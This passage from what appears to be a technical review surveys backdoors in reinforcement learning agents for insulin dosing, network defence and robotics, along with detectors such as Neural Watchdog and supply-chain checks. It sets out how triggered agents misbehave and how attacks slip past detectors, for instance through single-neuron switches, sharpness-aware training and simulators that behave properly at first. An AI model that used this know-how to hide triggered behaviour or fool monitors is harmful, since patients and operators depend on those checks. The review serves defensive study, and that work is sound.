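The replacement action also depends on the time step, not the current situation. An insulin agent under this system might deliver the usual lunchtime dose to someone who hadn't eaten. If the agent made a decision every five minutes, waiting for five abnormal steps would take 25 minutes, long enough for several large doses. A backdoor that keeps a network defender idle would look normal. If the agent suddenly isolated several machines during a real attack, BehaviorGuard might treat this as abnormal and stop it.

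### Watching the neurons

The missing tile got past the filter because it looked normal on the screen. Vyas and colleagues reasoned that the agent must still react to a trigger internally, and that this might show in its neurons' activity. Their detector, which Vyas calls Neural Watchdog in his thesis, learns the normal range of each neuron's activity from clean runs and raises an alarm if too many neurons go outside their range.

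They tested it in a version of MiniGrid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, whose position changes from run to run. The trigger was a cross of ordinary lava squares, which made the backdoored agent walk into the lava. They trained a clean agent and a backdoored agent with PPO for 60 million frames each, and both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 runs without the trigger.

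The researchers set the normal ranges from 10,000 clean runs and tried nine pairs of upper and lower limits. The best detector counted a neuron as abnormal if its activity was in the lowest or highest 2% of its clean values. It detected 92% of runs with the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of runs without it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers detected with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 0.94. The highest area under the curve (AUC) is reported as 0.98 in the results section but 0.96 in the introduction. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a triggered run higher than a clean one.

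These scores are probably better than a user could expect, because Vyas and colleagues tried 720 settings (80 alarm thresholds with each pair of limits) and report the best. A user who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered runs on which to compare settings.

The F1 score also applies to a test in which half of the runs contain the trigger. If only one run in 10,000 contained it, there would be about 300 false alarms for each run with the trigger, and only about one alarm in 330 would be genuine. Staff who kept receiving false alarms might start to ignore all alarms.

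The response to an alarm also matters. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a Bentham's Gaze post about the same research, suggests that a self-driving car could hand control to its driver. An insulin system could switch to a simple controller like the one in GlucOS, so an occasional false alarm would do little harm. A network operator has no equally quick replacement, because the staff who would take over are slower than the agent.

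It is also unclear whether the detector would catch the later InfrectroRL attack, which uses only one neuron in each layer as its switch. In clean operation, about 4% of readings fall outside the best detector's normal range, or around ten neurons in a layer of 256, so one more would not stand out. Measuring how far each neuron goes outside its range might work better, since InfrectroRL amplifies the signal.

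### Does safety training help?

Developers can train an agent to respect safety constraints as well as earn rewards. In this approach, called safe RL, each step has a safety cost in addition to its reward. The agent tries to maximise its return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \kappa$$

For an insulin agent, the cost might be time with dangerously low glucose.

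Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, planted backdoors in such agents. The attacker controls training and prepares two policies, one that stays within the limit and one that ignores it to earn more reward. In normal situations, the backdoored agent learns to imitate the safe policy and avoid the unsafe policy's actions. When the trigger is present, it learns to do the reverse.

They tested the attack on three simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The trigger was five vases in a particular arrangement, so an attacker could set off the attack without tampering with the robot's sensors. The table shows averages for one of the three safety methods they used, with the trigger present in about one training run in ten. The cost limit was 25.

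| Robot | Cost without trigger | Cost with trigger | Reward without trigger | Reward with trigger | Clean agent's cost with the same vases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 16.3 | 41.9 | 18.0 | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Point | 22.6 | 45.9 | 15.9 | 21.7 | 26.3 |
| Ant | 19.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 | 34.3 | 22.0 |

Without the trigger, all three backdoored robots stayed within the limit. The vases alone don't explain the rise in cost, because a clean agent's cost was much lower with the same arrangement (last column). But costs varied greatly from run to run, and the Ant's average exceeded the limit only slightly.

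Guo and colleagues tested a backdoor in 45 combinations of robot, safety method and trigger frequency. By their own criteria, it was both effective and well hidden in 40. In four of the five failures, the trigger appeared in only about one training run in 25, the lowest frequency in that comparison.

Safety training therefore offers no protection if the attacker controls it. The rewards also rose when the trigger was present, because the agent could take shortcuts through hazards. A defence that looks only for falling rewards would miss this attack, so it would need to track safety costs as well. Guo and colleagues argue that BIRD doesn't apply to their attack, but they didn't test this. A limit enforced outside the agent, such as the dose limit in GlucOS, would still work.

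### Training aids that help or hinder an attacker

Neural networks often become less able to learn as RL training goes on, and developers use several methods to prevent this. *Angel or Demon* examined how these methods affect backdoors in 14,664 cases, covering seven methods, five combinations of them and four attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets. The tasks were simple control problems and simulated robots.

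The aids had a modest effect on the attack success rate when the attacker planted the backdoor during the original training. They had a larger effect when the attacker downloaded a finished agent, trained it further to add a backdoor and republished it. In these cases, weight clipping, which prevents any weight from becoming too large, lowered the attack success rate by an average of 17%. It also lowered performance on the normal task by 20%, which made the backdoored agents easier to spot.

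Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) had the opposite effect. It steers training towards weights that can change slightly without making the network much worse. On the robot tasks, it raised the backdoor's average success rate from 17.8% to 32.6% and improved normal performance. Combining SAM with other aids raised the backdoor's success rate to as much as 41.8%. According to the study, this is because SAM strengthens the updates that teach the backdoor and makes the result more stable.

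A developer can use these findings when choosing how to train an agent, but they offer little protection to someone who downloads one, because an attacker who retrains an agent can choose which aids to use.

The study also suggests detecting backdoors during training by tracking sharpness, which measures how much the network's error rises when its weights change slightly. Sharpness varied over a range more than seven times as wide during an attack. But normal values differ between tasks, and sudden changes may have other causes. SAM, the aid that helped attackers most, also removed almost all of the extra sharpness, so it would hide this warning sign. The buyer of a finished agent couldn't use the method without records of its training.

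### What a hospital, utility or network operator would need

The table compares what each defence requires. Yu and colleagues measured most of the running times on Atari games, using one powerful graphics card.

| Defence | Clean data | Simulator | Access to the network inside the agent | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti and colleagues' filter | Yes | Not if clean records exist | No | About 1 hour to prepare; agent then runs 5.6 times slower |
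| SHINE | No | Yes, for retraining | Yes | 6.75 hours |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes, for retraining | Yes | About 1.3 hours |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | No | Yes, and a trusted one | No | Many simulated runs |
| BehaviorGuard | Yes | Not if clean records exist | Only action probabilities | 19 minutes to prepare; agent then runs 18% slower |
| Neural Watchdog | Yes | Not if clean records exist | Yes | Very little once the clean runs exist |

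It is uncertain how long the filter takes to run, since Vyas and colleagues reported that it took several days, longer than training the agent. Apart from this, computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle, although a detailed power grid simulator may run much more slowly than a game.

A hospital would have plenty of glucose records but probably no access to the network inside a commercial insulin system. It also couldn't retrain the system, because that would change an approved medical device. SHINE and BIRD are therefore more realistic for the manufacturer to use. The hospital could ask the manufacturer for test results, or supply records for an independent check.

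Utilities and battery owners have years of meter readings and prices, but their contract with the supplier determines whether they can examine the agent. They should therefore ask for access before they buy it. An ambulance service is in a similar position, but would first have to check its call records for false calls before using them.

Network operators are better placed to use these methods, because they already need a simulated network for training and may have to retrain the agent whenever the real network changes. But they have difficulty finding clean data. An intruder can stay undetected for weeks, so records from a period that seemed quiet may include hostile activity.

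The defences that researchers have tested on agents of these kinds address problems other than backdoors. Gunn and colleagues removed influential trajectories from a pricing agent's training data, and Han and colleagues corrected false readings for a network-defence agent.

### Checking where an agent came from

A buyer can also reduce the risk by controlling which files and simulators go into building an agent. Vyas and colleagues, in their work on corrupted components, call for checks on the whole supply chain and records of where each model came from. They base their analysis on SLSA, a public framework for securing each stage of making software, from source code to finished package.

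A digital signature lets the user check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed. If an InfrectroRL attacker edited a published agent and uploaded it again, this check would reveal the change, provided the user checked for the original developer's key. It wouldn't help if the developer were dishonest or had lost control of the key. Vyas and colleagues cite a 2024 incident (CVE-2024-3094) in which official releases of XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, contained malicious code.

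Pinning means installing one exact version of each component and checking its digital fingerprint. This protects against someone later substituting a different package, as happened with torchtriton. But if the pinned version is already malicious, the user will keep installing it. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves a new version.

Independent retraining is a stronger measure. A second team trains another agent with different software and a different simulator, and the buyer either uses that agent instead or runs both and investigates when they disagree. The second team must not reuse the first team's components, since a corrupted rollout buffer would put the same backdoor into both agents. Agents without backdoors may still disagree often. In GlucOS, the two controllers proposed the same rate only a third of the time. Separate training also doesn't protect against poisoned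 records that both teams use.

Comparing simulators could reveal an attack such as Daze. The user starts both simulators in the same state, gives them the same actions and compares the results. If a malicious simulator adds its trigger to 1% of steps, a test of 1,000 steps would almost certainly include one. At 0.3%, the rate in the Atari experiments, the chance of missing it would be

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

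or about 5%, assuming that triggers appear independently. Honest simulators also differ, especially if they model weather or patients in different ways, so the user would have to look for isolated jumps rather than exact agreement. A careful attacker could also make the simulator behave properly for the first million steps. It would be safer to repeat the comparison during training, on steps that the agent is actually learning from.

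Operators also need to check the agent after installation. Vyas's thesis describes InfRLhammer, which plants a backdoor by flipping individual bits in the memory of a computer running a clean agent. The thesis lists moving such attacks from simulation to real equipment as future work. An operator could guard against them by regularly comparing the weights in memory with a signed copy, which would be quick for a small network. A hospital would need the manufacturer to build this check into the device.
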